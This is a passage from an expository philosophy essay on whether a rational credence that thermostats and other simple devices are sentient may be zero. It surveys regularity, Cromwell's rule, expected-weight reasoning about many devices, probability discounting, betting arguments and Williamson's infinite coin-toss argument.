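# Regularity and whether credence in thermostat sentience may rationally be zero

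## Credence, sentience and why zero matters

In the philosophy of probability, regularity is the principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to what is impossible, so even a silly hypothesis gets some positive probability if it could be true. On most subjects, obeying the principle makes little practical difference, since people mostly act the same way on a one-in-a-trillion chance as on no chance at all. It may matter more for the question of which things can feel pleasure and pain. It is not obviously impossible for a thermostat to feel something, so if regularity is right, it seems a rational person must give that hypothesis some small probability. The world contains an enormous number of thermostats, processor chips and other devices about as simple, and multiplying a tiny probability by that many devices can produce what looks like a serious moral claim.

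Most people who hear this argument will suspect a mistake. The mistake may be in the first step, since perhaps a rational person can be certain that thermostats feel nothing and put the probability that they are sentient at zero. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality allows that.

### Sentience and simple devices

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, defines it similarly in *Moral Circle Explosion*, a handbook chapter on which beings deserve moral consideration. He assumes there that sentience is enough for moral standing, so people have a duty to consider the interests of any sentient being for its own sake.

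Consciousness is broader than sentience, because a being is conscious if it has any experience at all, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. A creature that saw a grey patch and neither liked nor disliked it would be conscious without being sentient. A rational person's confidence that a thermostat is sentient therefore cannot exceed their confidence that it is conscious. If they are certain that it has no experience, they should also be certain that it is not sentient. But they could suspect that it has some faint experience and still doubt that anything is good or bad for it. Writers on the subject often discuss consciousness and treat it as a proxy for sentience, so their numbers need careful interpretation.

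A thermostat has a part that responds to temperature and a switch that turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. A bare processor (a CPU with no sophisticated program running on it) steps through elementary instructions. Here, "simple device" means either of these or a similar machine. The two differ in ways that matter on some theories of consciousness, but both are good test cases because hardly anyone believes that they feel anything.

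### Credence and Cromwell's rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, measured from 0 to 1. Credence 1 is certainty that the claim is true, and credence 0 is certainty that it is false. Most people have credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. A person who says that thermostats have no feelings might have credence 0 in thermostat sentience or credence one in a billion, because people ordinarily use the same words for both.

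The standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalization. On learning some evidence E, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H given E. Bayes' theorem says how to work that out:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The old credence in the hypothesis, P(H), is a factor in the numerator. If it is 0, the new credence is also 0 whatever the evidence, provided the evidence had a prior probability above 0. The credence then stays at 0 for as long as the person follows the rule.

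This is the reasoning behind Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a prior probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical falsehoods and logical truths. A prior probability is the one a person holds before seeing the evidence. According to Statistics How To, a reference website, the statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell. In August 1650, after the Scots had invited the son of the executed Charles I to be their king, Cromwell wrote to the synod of the Church of Scotland asking its members to reconsider, and begged them "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible that you may be mistaken".

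In Lindley's example, someone thinks the moon cannot be made of green cheese and so gives that possibility a probability of zero. Even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese, this person would remain unconvinced, which Lindley found absurd. He recommended giving the possibility a small probability, and thought one in a million would be enough.

Suppose the astronauts' samples are a billion times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. For someone who started with a credence of one in a million that it is cheese, the evidence raises the odds from about one to a million to about a thousand to one in favour. Someone who started at zero stays at zero, because zero times a billion is zero.

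Cromwell's rule is closely related to regularity, but the rule is advice to statisticians about which prior probabilities to start with, while regularity is a claim about what rationality requires of anyone. Versions of regularity differ over which kind of impossibility permits credence 0. The strictest version permits it only for logical contradictions. Others permit it for anything that could not have been the case however the world had turned out, or for anything the person has already ruled out with certainty. "This thermostat is sentient" contains no contradiction, at least on its face, so the strictest version forbids credence 0 in it. A version tied to what a person has ruled out is much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy.

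Lindley's point about learning is only one of several arguments for regularity, and it applies less neatly to the thermostat than to the moon, because nobody can collect a sample of a thermostat's experience. The nearest equivalent would be a well-confirmed theory of consciousness that implied simple devices are sentient. Someone with credence 0 in thermostat sentience could not accept that implication, however good the theory was in every other respect.

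### A trillion devices

A credence of zero seems to be a problem for people who want to keep learning. It also matters to ethics, because expected value calculations multiply the credence that a thermostat is sentient by the moral stakes if it is, so a credence of zero gives its possible interests no weight.

Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, describes what he calls the expected weight view, on which we decide how much a being counts by multiplying the probability that it is conscious by the welfare at stake if it is. In his example, if an ant has a one in ten chance of being conscious, and a conscious ant could suffer a tenth as much as a person, then an ant's worst apparent pain should count for about a hundredth as much as a human's.

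Now take an invented example. There are 10^12 simple devices, a trillion of them. A person has a credence of 10^-6, one in a million, that such devices are sentient. If they are, each has a thousandth (10^-3) of the welfare of a human. The expected weight of the whole population is

10^12 × 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 1,000 humans.

If the credence is 0, the total is 0.

None of these figures comes from evidence, but they show how the total depends on the credence and the number of devices. Lowering the credence reduces the total only in proportion. At a credence of one in a billion, the trillion devices together weigh as much as one human, and a thousandfold increase in the number of devices brings the total back to 1,000. For any positive credence, however small, enough devices would make the total as large as anyone likes. Unless we change how the sum works, only a credence of zero removes the devices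 from it whatever their number.

The figure of 1,000 is also an expected value, not an estimate of how many humans' worth of sentient beings exist among the machines. The devices all work in the same way, so presumably either all of them are sentient or none are. The person in the example thinks it overwhelmingly likely that none are, with a one-in-a-million chance of a population that matters as much as a billion humans. People who are happy to add up ordinary risks may be reluctant to do so when the chance is so small and the stakes so large, and much of the resistance to the conclusion probably comes from this.

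*Bacteria plants and graded sentience*, a page on the website Reducing Suffering, makes a calculation of this form for insects. It multiplies a 40% probability that insects are sentient by a 50% chance of weighing them at least a tenth as much as a human, which gives each insect an expected moral weight of at least 0.02 of a human's. With about 10^18 insects alive, their total weight equals that of around 10^16 humans, compared with the roughly 10^10 humans who exist. The author has reasons for thinking that insects might well be sentient, so this calculation doesn't depend on regularity. For a thermostat, regularity's ban on zero may be the main reason to assign any probability of sentience at all.

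### Nonzero and non-negligible

Sebo writes that, on one interpretation, the expected weight view implies that people should attribute at least a little consciousness to every entity with a nonzero chance of being conscious. Given the current state of the science, this could include "if not all entities in the universe, then at least very many of them". His list includes plants, fungi, bacteria, viruses, chatbots, robots, brain regions and insect colonies. It does not include thermostats, but if a nonzero chance is the only condition and regularity is true, it is hard to see what would exclude them.

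On a stricter interpretation, the chance of sentience must be non-negligible. Sebo, citing the philosopher Bradley Monton, reports that proposed thresholds for this tend to lie between one in ten quadrillion and one in ten thousand. The devices in the invented example, at one in a million, exceed the lower threshold by a factor of ten billion but fall short of the upper one, so whether they count depends on which threshold is used.

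Sebo does not need to settle this, because all these views agree about any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness, and he thinks many beings meet that standard. In 2023 he and Robert Long argued from the same threshold that some AI systems will deserve moral consideration by 2030. They chose one in a thousand as a concession to sceptics, and both think the true threshold is much lower. The strategy works well for beings that show some positive evidence of consciousness. It does not help with simple devices, because a sceptic will put their chance of consciousness far below one in a thousand, and the whole issue is the disputed range between that figure and zero.

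In the older handbook chapter, Sebo assigns a "low but non-zero" probability of sentience to nematodes, microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons each, because they pursue some stimuli and avoid others. He assigns the same to plants because they have capacities for perception, learning and memory. He is more tentative about existing robots, computer programs and video-game characters. He says people might be confident that these are not sentient, but asks whether they can be certain. He leaves that question open, while regularity implies that they cannot be.

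The most direct statement of the problem comes from an online exchange. In *Principles for AI Welfare Research* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sebo argues that even if each digital being has only a small chance of having small amounts of welfare, a big enough population might have a lot of welfare in expectation. In a reply, Vasco Grilo, who describes himself as a generalist quantitative researcher, proposed asking about a system's expected welfare range instead of whether it is sentient. A welfare range is roughly the distance between the best and the worst that a being can feel. Grilo argued that every system has a positive expected welfare range, because a distance cannot be negative and nobody can be 100% sure that it is zero.

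The arithmetic is sound. If none of the possible values is below zero, and at least one with some probability is above it, their probability-weighted average must be above zero. But the argument depends on the premise that nobody can be fully sure, which amounts to regularity applied to welfare. Grilo's comment gives no argument for this premise, and a reader who thinks certainty is sometimes reasonable will not accept it.

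Elsewhere Grilo is more interested in how much welfare a mind would have than in whether it could be sentient at all. In a comment collected in *All of Vasco Grilo's Comments + Replies*, he complains that discussions of digital minds focus on how many there will be and how likely they are to be conscious, without multiplying by how much welfare each would have. In another he suggests that people who care about invertebrates watch for "digital soil animals or microorganisms", by which he means simple AI agents or algorithms. These come closer to the simplicity of a thermostat, though a simple algorithm may still do much more than a thermostat does.

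### Belief and decision

Sebo replied that Grilo's conclusion alone does not oblige anyone to give moral weight to every system. A person could accept that all systems are potential subjects of welfare, and that all subjects of welfare deserve moral weight, but still give no weight to extremely low risks.

The reply does not dispute Grilo's premise but draws a different conclusion from it. Philosophers call this approach probability discounting. A person who discounts keeps a small credence unchanged but ignores it, or gives it less than proportional weight, when deciding what to do. In the invented example, a discounter with a threshold of one in ten thousand would still believe there is a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion sentient devices, but would plan as though there were none. The threshold applies to small chances of every kind, so the discounter would also ignore a one-in-a-million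 chance of a fatal accident, which some people will want to take into account.

Discounting small risks changes how a person decides, but whether credence in thermostat sentience may rationally be zero is a question about belief. Someone could answer it either way whether or not they discount. Changing the belief is attractive because it affects only the thermostat. If a person may be certain that thermostats feel nothing, the trillion devices add nothing to the sum and every other small risk keeps its weight.

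There are three proposals for setting aside the possibility that a thermostat is sentient. A dogmatist, in the sense relevant here, claims to know that it is not sentient and on that basis has credence 0 that it is. Rounding means admitting that the evidence leaves a small positive credence but replacing it with 0 in what one believes, reports or calculates with. Practical certainty means reasoning, for certain purposes, as if thermostats were not sentient, while one's credence that they are not stays a little below 1. This is close enough to discounting that the two may not really differ.

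## Arguments that only the impossible gets credence zero

These proposals would be unnecessary if a person could rationally give thermostat sentience a credence of zero and leave it there, but several arguments for regularity count against this. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2014) set out four of them as numbered premises and rejected all four. He was thinking mainly about examples that involve infinite precision, and some of his replies work less well for a thermostat.

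Easwaran states regularity in terms of doxastic possibilities, the ways things could be that a person has not ruled out with certainty. On his version, a rational person has credence 0 in a claim only if they are certain that it is false. Easwaran distinguishes credence 0 from certainty of falsehood, which people usually treat as the same thing, so this principle is not the truism it sounds like. He thinks someone can give a claim credence 0 and still admit that it might be true, such as the claim that a dart will land exactly on one infinitely thin line.

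Some people who give thermostat sentience credence zero are certain that thermostats feel nothing, while others admit that thermostats might feel something. Easwaran's version of regularity rules out credence zero only for those who admit the possibility. Ruling it out for those who are certain requires the further principle that nobody may be certain that a claim is false when the claim is possible in some more objective sense.

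Most defenders of regularity wanted that stronger result. According to Weng Hong Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap had logical possibility in mind, while David Lewis seems to have meant truth in at least one metaphysically possible world, a way things could really have been.

### Stubbornness

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, gave the best-known argument in 1980. He imagined someone who starts with credence 0 in something possible and learns only by conditionalization, and he objected that this person would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms argued similarly in the same year, and Lindley's moon of green cheese makes the same point for statisticians. Filled out a little, the argument is:

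1. A rational person responds to evidence by conditionalization.
2. Anything that can serve as evidence had a prior probability above 0.
3. If a person's credence in a claim is 0, conditionalizing on evidence of that kind leaves it at 0.
4. For any claim that a reasonable person regards as possible, some evidence would give them a high credence in it.
5. So a reasonable person does not have credence 0 in any claim they regard as possible.

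Suppose someone starts with a credence of 10^-6 that a device is sentient, and then gets evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the device is sentient than if it isn't. The prior odds are about one to a million. Multiplying by 10,000 gives odds of one to a hundred, so the new credence is about 1%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to a hundred to one in favour, or about 99%. Someone who started with a credence of 0 would still have a credence of 0 after both pieces of evidence.

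Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, reaches a similar conclusion using a scale recommended by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the logarithm of the odds measured in decibels. On this scale a credence of one in a million is about −60 decibels, the evidence adds 40, and the result is −20, which is the same 1%. Credences of 0 and 1 would be at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move anyone to or from them. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities.

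The decibel scale shows clearly how far zero is from one in a million. But it adds little to the argument about stubbornness, because zero is an ordinary point on the usual probability scale, and switching to a scale where it has no finite value can't show that nobody should hold it. That conclusion also goes further than regularity, which allows credence zero in the impossible. The probability axioms require zero for contradictions, so without it there would be no number for the chance that a coin lands both heads and tails.

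A thermostat's behaviour seems unable to provide evidence that is 10,000 times likelier if the thermostat is sentient. A thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees because of how its sensor and switch work, and an engineer can predict everything it does without mentioning feelings. (If it did something an engineer could not explain, the natural conclusion would be that it wasn't a simple device.) A sentient thermostat would presumably behave in the same way as an insentient one, so its behaviour is equally likely on both hypotheses. Observing that behaviour therefore leaves a credence of 10^-6 unchanged, just as it would a credence of zero.

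Evidence from theories of consciousness is more promising. Suppose that a theory T implies that simple devices such as thermostats are sentient, and predicts the results of experiments on human patients far better than its rivals do. The factor of 10,000 could then come from experiments on humans alone. But a coherent person cannot be more confident of T than of thermostat sentience, because T implies it. Someone with credence 0 in thermostat sentience must therefore also have credence 0 in T and in every other theory with the same implication, however well these theories predict the results in humans.

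Even this evidence could raise credence in T only so far. For any theory like T, somebody could propose another, T*, that makes the same claims about humans but exempts simple devices. Both predict the same experimental results, so the experiments cannot favour one over the other. If a person began with credence 10^-6 in T and 10^-3 in T*, and the experiments eliminated everything else, their credence in T would rise a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand. That could matter a good deal for a trillion devices, but any further rise would have to come from considerations such as simplicity.

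Easwaran thinks the stubbornness argument fails whether or not claims with credence 0 can serve as evidence. He prefers accounts on which conditional credence can have a value even when the evidence had credence 0. On these accounts, a credence of 0 can rise to any value, provided the evidence also had credence 0. If such evidence is available, people are not stuck at 0. If it isn't, he thinks it isn't stubborn to refuse a high credence to something nobody could ever learn.

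That seems right about the dart, because nobody could see that it had landed exactly on an infinitely thin line. It seems less convincing for scientific hypotheses, and an example in Alexander Pruss's *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity* (2021) suggests why. A person can have as evidence that a multimeter seems to show 3.1 volts, but beings like us cannot have relativity theory itself as evidence. We come to believe it through ordinary observations, each of which had some positive probability beforehand. Someone who started with credence 0 in relativity would stay at 0 despite these observations, and this does look like a fault. Thermostat sentience is more like relativity than like the dart, because any evidence for it will be indirect and consist of ordinary experimental results.

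Pruss then argues that the wish to avoid stubbornness leads to more than regularity. He says we want people to be able to confirm relativity before the heat death of the universe, perhaps within one lifetime, and not merely given infinite time. People can make only finitely many observations in that time, so a sufficiently tiny prior is no better than zero. He gives 10^-100 as an example of a prior that is too low. That figure may be poorly chosen, since a hypothesis could overcome it by correctly predicting 350 tosses of a coin that everyone else thought fair. But some smaller number would serve, so a person could satisfy regularity and still be stubborn.

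But Pruss does not think that every contingent claim has to be confirmable. He wouldn't expect anyone to confirm that an astronomically large number of fair coin tosses had all come up heads. Thermostat sentience is confirmable, like relativity, only if a science of consciousness can provide evidence about machines so unlike us. If it can, a credence of zero would stop us from learning from that evidence. Otherwise, a credence of 10^-6 would be as fixed as a credence of 0, and we would need some other reason to choose between them.

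### Learning the improbable

Lewis's other argument concerns the evidence one learns, and it comes from the way he defined conditional credence. He wanted it to make sense to conditionalize on any claim true in at least one possible world. In Easwaran's reconstruction, the argument is:

1. A person can learn any claim they regard as possible.
2. On learning E, a rational person replaces their credence in every claim H with their old credence in H given E.
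3. Credence in H given E is P(H and E) / P(E), which has no value when P(E) is 0.
4. Learning cannot leave a rational person with no credences.
5. So a rational person does not have credence 0 in any claim they regard as possible.

As it stands, this argument hardly applies to thermostats. Nobody will ever learn that a thermostat is in pain the way one learns a meter reading. Pruss makes the general point that a difficulty in conditionalizing on certain claims is no reason to avoid credence zero in claims that nobody would ever conditionalize on.

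The ratio formula for conditional credence also causes trouble when people suppose that thermostats are sentient. It seems sensible to say that if they are, bare processors very probably are too. But a person with credence 0 in thermostat sentience cannot express this as a ratio, because it would be zero divided by zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has a simpler example. Someone knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. Their credence that the bias lies in a given range equals the width of that range, so their credence that it is exactly one half is 0. Yet their credence that the coin will land heads, given that it is fair, should surely be one half.

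Lewis's solution was to keep the ratio and let some credences be infinitesimal. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi preferred to give up the ratio as a definition and treat conditional credence as basic. On their approach a person has a credence in A given B for every consistent B, whatever the probability of B, and these credences must obey a multiplication rule:

P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C)

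Unconditional credence is then credence given a logical truth. The rule implies the old ratio when B has positive credence. If B has credence 0, both sides equal 0 whatever the credence in A given B, so the rule allows that credence to take any value. A person could have credence 0 that thermostats are sentient and credence 0.9 that processors are sentient given that thermostats are. This is Easwaran's reply to the learning argument. Since several well-developed accounts of this kind exist, he thinks defenders of regularity must show that the ratio account is the only acceptable one.

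John Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, doubts that this repair achieves much. He accepts that people do learn things they had given credence 0. But many different sets of conditional credences fit the same unconditional credences. Two people might both give credence 0 to some astonishing observation, yet if they made it, one would become 90% confident that thermostats are sentient while the other would hardly change their mind. Both can satisfy Popper's axioms. Earman calls it "empty advice" to tell people to choose some set of conditional credences, because this amounts to telling them to choose some strategy for revising their beliefs.

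He also objects that the repair doesn't last. After a person learns F, their new conditional credences are undefined for conditions incompatible with F, so they must choose new values if they want a complete set. This objection seems less serious, because the gap matters only if the person later learns something that contradicts F. They would then have to give up a certainty, which some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, treat as a different kind of change from ordinary learning.

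Earman thinks regularity itself fares no better. Suppose someone starts with regular credences and learns for certain that a coin has landed heads. Conditionalization reduces their credence in tails to 0, though tails was possible, so they lose regularity as soon as they learn anything for certain. Easwaran's version survives because learning heads also removes tails from the person's doxastic possibilities. Versions that refer to logical or metaphysical possibility must avoid the objection another way. Lewis applied his version only to credences held before any experience. Others say that evidence never makes anyone completely certain, and they use Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain learning. On that rule, a glimpse of the coin might raise credence in heads from 50% to 95% without reducing credence in tails to 0. Earman agrees that Jeffrey's rule preserves regularity if all learning is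 uncertain, but he thinks that insisting on uncertainty is self-serving.

Limiting regularity to starting credences would not justify a credence of zero in thermostat sentience now. If someone starts with regular credences and updates only by conditionalization, their credence in a claim can fall to zero only when the evidence contradicts it. Nothing anyone has observed about thermostats contradicts their being sentient, so that person's credence in thermostat sentience will still be positive, though perhaps very small.

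### Betting

In 1955, Kemeny and Shimony published versions of a betting argument that extends the standard one for the probability axioms, known as a Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example of the standard kind. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. If they buy both, they spend $105 and get back $100, so they lose $5 whether or not the claim is true.

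The argument for regularity uses a single bet:

1. A rational person with credence P(H) in H regards P(H) × $1 as a fair price for buying or selling a bet that pays $1 if H is true.
2. No rational person regards a bet as fair if, for all they know for certain, they might lose and they could not possibly gain.
3. Anyone who sells the bet for $0 loses $1 if H is true and gains nothing if H is false.
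4. So a rational person does not have credence 0 in any claim they regard as possible.

In the blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, Richard Pettigrew calls this an "almost-Dutch Book" because it creates a possible loss with no possible gain, rather than a sure loss. Refusing the bet weakly dominates selling it, which means that refusing is never worse and might be better.

A possible loss is a weaker objection to someone's credences than a sure loss. The person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 can see their own mistake, because they approve of two bets that together are certain to cost them money. A person who sells a bet on thermostat sentience for nothing has made no such mistake, because they can agree that they would lose if thermostats were sentient and still say that the probability of this is zero. Earman doesn't think this person has much to worry about. He adds that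 some other arguments for the probability axioms, such as those that score credences for accuracy, don't support regularity either.

Timothy Williamson has a more alarming version of the argument, which Easwaran discusses. Anyone with credence 0 in thermostat sentience ought to accept a penny in return for agreeing to be tortured if thermostats turn out to be sentient. Most people would refuse, which might suggest that their credence isn't zero. But as Easwaran points out, the argument seems to prove too much. Someone who cared only about expected value would also accept if their credence were positive but small enough, and most people would probably refuse even then. Their refusal may reflect their attitude to torture more than their credence in thermostat sentience.

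Easwaran agrees that selling the bet for nothing would be a bad idea, but he does not think a person with credence 0 must regard the sale as fair. He replaces the first premise with a weaker one, on which prices below the credence favour a buyer and prices above it favour a seller. At exactly $0, selling and refusing have the same expected value, so something other than expected value can break the tie. The seller might lose and cannot win, which is a good reason to refuse. The standard argument still works with the weaker premise, because the prices can be shifted slightly in the person's favour while still guaranteeing them a loss, but the argument for regularity fails because any price above zero for the thermostat bet gives the seller a possible gain.

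Easwaran's tie-breaker would have a small practical effect. Suppose a company can choose between two thermostat designs that cost the same and work equally well, but one would cause more suffering if thermostats could suffer. Someone who has credence 0 in thermostat sentience but still considers it possible has a reason to choose the design that would cause less. That reason disappears if this design costs a cent more. At a credence of 10^-6, the possible suffering would justify paying the cent if there were enough thermostats, and might justify paying a great deal if there were a trillion.

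Another problem is that nobody knows how to settle a bet on thermostat sentience. A thermostat cannot tell us whether it is sentient, and no test would satisfy both sides. The bettors could agree to accept the majority view of consciousness scientists in 2100, but then they would be betting on what scientists will say, and a person could easily think it more likely that scientists will say thermostats are sentient than that thermostats are sentient. If no one ever settles the bet, the person who sold it never loses any money. One could say that the real bets are decisions about how to treat thermostats, where any harm would happen whether or not anyone found out. That makes better sense of the argument, but the argument then depends on our moral reasons and not on the threat of losing money.

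A different series of bets avoids the problem of settlement, because the person buys back the bet before anyone has to settle it. The method comes from a standard argument for conditionalization by Lewis and Paul Teller, which Earman describes. Suppose that someone has credence 0 in thermostat sentience but plans to raise it to 50% if a certain experiment succeeds, and that they give the experiment a 10% chance. A bookmaker could make three offers, each of which looks favourable to this person at the time:

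- Before the experiment, the person sells for 1 cent a bet that pays $1 if the experiment succeeds and thermostats are sentient.
- Also before it, they pay 2 cents for a bet that pays 25 cents if the experiment succeeds.
- If the experiment succeeds, they buy back the $1 bet for 49 cents.

If it succeeds, they have received 26 cents and spent 51, a loss of 25 cents. If it fails, they have received 1 cent and spent 2, a loss of 1 cent. They lose either way, without anyone having to find out whether a thermostat feels anything.

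This result shows that a person should not combine a credence of zero with a plan to abandon it if something happens that they think has a real chance of happening. It doesn't show that the zero itself is irrational. Even the narrower conclusion is open to dispute. Earman reports the criticism that arguments of this type give only practical reasons for changing one's credences by conditionalization and don't show that doing otherwise is irrational. Still, the combination is odd, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an experiment will rightly make them 50% confident of thermostat sentience seems to have some confidence in it already.

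Having no credence in thermostat sentience, not even zero, does not always protect a person from the betting argument, as Pettigrew shows. Adapting his example, suppose a person has credence one half that it will rain tomorrow, and also one half that it will rain and thermostats feel nothing, but has no credence in the claim about thermostats alone. This leaves no credence for the possibility that it rains and thermostats feel something. The person would sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains and thermostats feel nothing. The bets cancel out unless it rains and thermostats feel something, in which case the person loses £10. To avoid this, they would have to leave thermostats out of their credences altogether, including their credences in combined claims.

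### More likely than a contradiction

Easwaran suspects that the real motive for regularity is a thought that defenders rarely state. A thermostat that feels something is a strange idea, but a thermostat that is both on and off at the same moment is impossible. Surely we should be at least slightly more confident in the strange idea. As an argument, this becomes:

1. A person should be more confident in a claim they regard as possible than in a contradiction.
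2. If a rational person is more confident in one claim than in another, they give it a higher credence.
3. A rational person's credence in a contradiction is 0.
4. So a rational person's credence in any claim they regard as possible is above 0.

This argument has an advantage in the thermostat case. It requires neither evidence nor a way to settle a bet, so it would apply even if nobody could ever learn anything about thermostat sentience. It will not persuade someone who is already certain that thermostats feel nothing, since they can deny that thermostat sentience is one of their doxastic possibilities. But anyone who hesitates to say they are certain will probably find the first premise attractive.

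Easwaran rejects the second premise. In his view, a person's credence in a claim is only part of a full description of their opinion about it. The description also includes the set of possibilities they have not ruled out, which may contain a world with sentient thermostats but no world where a contradiction is true. One could therefore say that a person is more confident in p than in q if p has the higher credence, or if p is true in every possibility where q is true and in some others. By this test, thermostat sentience ranks above a contradiction even if both have credence 0.

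This test leaves many claims unranked. Suppose a person has credence 0 that thermostats are sentient and credence 0 that spoons are, but thinks thermostats are the better candidates. Neither possibility includes the other, so the test does not rank them. Primitive conditional credence can. Supposing that at least one of the two is sentient, the person might have credence 80% that thermostats are and 30% that spoons are, with the 10% overlap being their credence that both are. They can then rank thermostat sentience above spoon sentience, and both above contradictions, while keeping an unconditional credence of 0 in all of them.

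These replies allow a person to drop regularity and keep something like the thought behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the remaining principle Comparative Regularity, which requires a person to judge a contingent claim more probable than a logical falsehood whenever they compare the two. Williamson has proposed a counterexample even to this. Joshua Thong's *Not staying regular?* (2025) raises a difficulty for the replies themselves, arguing that four claims cannot all be true. Two of them are that rational credences are ordinary real numbers and that relations between sets of possibilities, together with conditional and unconditional credences, determine which of two things a person is more confident in. Thong's proof involves a lottery over all the natural numbers and may never matter for thermostats, but it suggests that ranking every contingent claim above logical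 falsehoods, without giving each one a positive credence, is harder than it looks.

### Remaining able to learn

Easwaran thinks the learning argument establishes at most that people need a coherent way of responding to anything they might learn, though he doesn't claim to have refuted regularity. Lewis's worry about stubbornness leads to a similar demand, that a person should be able to change their mind about thermostats if they get a good enough reason. A credence of 0 is objectionable to the extent that it prevents this.

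For evidence that people can already foresee, this demand is hardly weaker than regularity. A coherent person's credence in a claim is the average of the credences they would have after each possible result of an inquiry, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that neuroscience will produce results that ought to make them 0.1% confident that thermostats are sentient. Their credence now should then be at least a thousandth of 0.1%, or one in a million. To stay at 0, they would have to give such results credence 0. Primitive conditional credence doesn't help, because it adds new values only where the evidence had credence 0, and this evidence has a credence of one in a thousand.

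The demand is weaker when nobody has foreseen the reason for changing one's mind. A future scientist may propose a theory of consciousness that no one has yet imagined. People today have no credence in that theory as such, and when they hear of it they will have to add it to their list of possibilities before they can conditionalize. Someone with zero credence in thermostat sentience could reconsider then, as they might after finding a mistake in their earlier reasoning. Lewis did not rule this out, since he assumed that conditionalization is one reasonable way to learn and expressly avoided assuming that it is the only one. Skyrms also allowed that some changes of belief might need rules from outside the probability calculus.

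Some philosophers would accept less than full regularity. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that classical probability can handle the cases of zero probability that come up in science if we choose credences that preserve "enough" regularity. If the aim is to be able to learn, "enough" might mean a positive credence in every hypothesis for which we can imagine getting evidence. Someone could then argue that thermostat sentience isn't such a hypothesis, but they would need to explain why no theory tested on humans could ever count in its favour. That is a strong claim to make when the science of sentience has hardly begun.

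Someone who gives thermostat sentience zero credence would also need to say what they would do if they turned out to be wrong. Suppose an unforeseen theory proves very successful and implies that thermostats feel something. They would know that they should reconsider, but their old credence of zero wouldn't help them choose a new one. Earman lists some options, including changing one's other credences as little as possible and leaving the choice to each person, but recommends none of them.

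## Exceptions to the principle, and whether the thermostat is one

Regularity may hold for most claims but have exceptions. Philosophers have described several kinds of claim that seem to deserve a credence of zero, or no credence at all, even though they are not obviously impossible. If thermostat sentience falls into any of these kinds, a person could reasonably refuse to give it a positive credence.

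### Darts and endless coin tosses

The best-known exceptions involve infinity. Suppose someone throws a dart with an infinitely fine point at a square board, and its chance of hitting any region is proportional to the region's area. The dart has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in a strip around the board's vertical midline that is a thousandth as wide as the board. The midline lies inside the strip, so the chance of hitting it can't be more than one in a thousand. A strip a millionth as wide lowers the limit to one in a million. For any positive number, a narrow enough strip shows that the number is too high, so the only ordinary number left is 0. Yet the dart could land on the midline, which is no harder to hit than any other vertical line.

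Easwaran's more realistic example is a physical constant that measurements have narrowed down to a range of values. A scientist could divide that range into a million intervals that seem about equally likely. Any exact value lies in one of these intervals, so credence in it should be at most about one in a million, and a finer division would lower that limit further.

An endless series of coin tosses has the same effect. A fair coin has a 1/2^n chance of landing heads on its first n tosses, so its chance of landing heads on every toss must be less than 1/2^n for every n.

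Lewis and Skyrms thought that regularity could survive these cases if some probabilities were infinitesimal, which means greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson proved that there are number systems larger than the reals, called the hyperreals, which include infinitesimals and obey the same basic arithmetic as the reals. The chance of hitting the line could then be one of these infinitesimals.

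Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads*, argued that this does not work for the coin. Let A be the claim that a penny lands heads on every toss, and let L be the claim that it lands heads on every toss from the second one on. In outline, his proof is:

1. A is true only if the first toss lands heads and L is true. The first toss is independent of the others, so P(A) = ½ × P(L).
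2. L describes an endless run of heads from a fair coin, just as A does, and only starts one toss later. So P(L) = P(A).
3. Therefore P(A) = ½ × P(A).
4. The only number equal to half of itself is 0, so P(A) = 0 and P(L) = 0.

Infinitesimals don't help, because half of an infinitesimal is a different, smaller infinitesimal.

Defenders of regularity usually attack step 2. A entails L, but L could be true without A, so they can say that L is twice as likely. Williamson supports the step with another coin. Suppose someone tosses the penny once a second from noon, and someone else tosses a nickel once a second, starting one second later. From the penny's second toss on, both coins are tossed at the same moments, so an endless run of heads on the nickel seems exactly as likely as L. But the nickel is also a fair coin tossed forever, and it seems that starting a second late shouldn't affect its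 chances, so its endless run also seems exactly as likely as A.

Williamson treated the two runs as equally likely because he took them to have the same structure, which Colin Howson, a philosopher of science, denied in 2017. Howson's *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019) claims that the argument had been refuted before Williamson published it. According to Easwaran, Ruth Weintraub accepts that the nickel is more likely than the penny to land heads every time. This is consistent, but it makes the probability of an endless run depend on when the run begins. Matthew Parker argues in *More trouble for regular probabilities* that the problem is general. If probabilities are regular, moving or rotating a set of outcomes can change its probability, even when the set is quite simple. Physical laws that are the same everywhere and at all times could not produce such chances.

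### More possibilities than numbers

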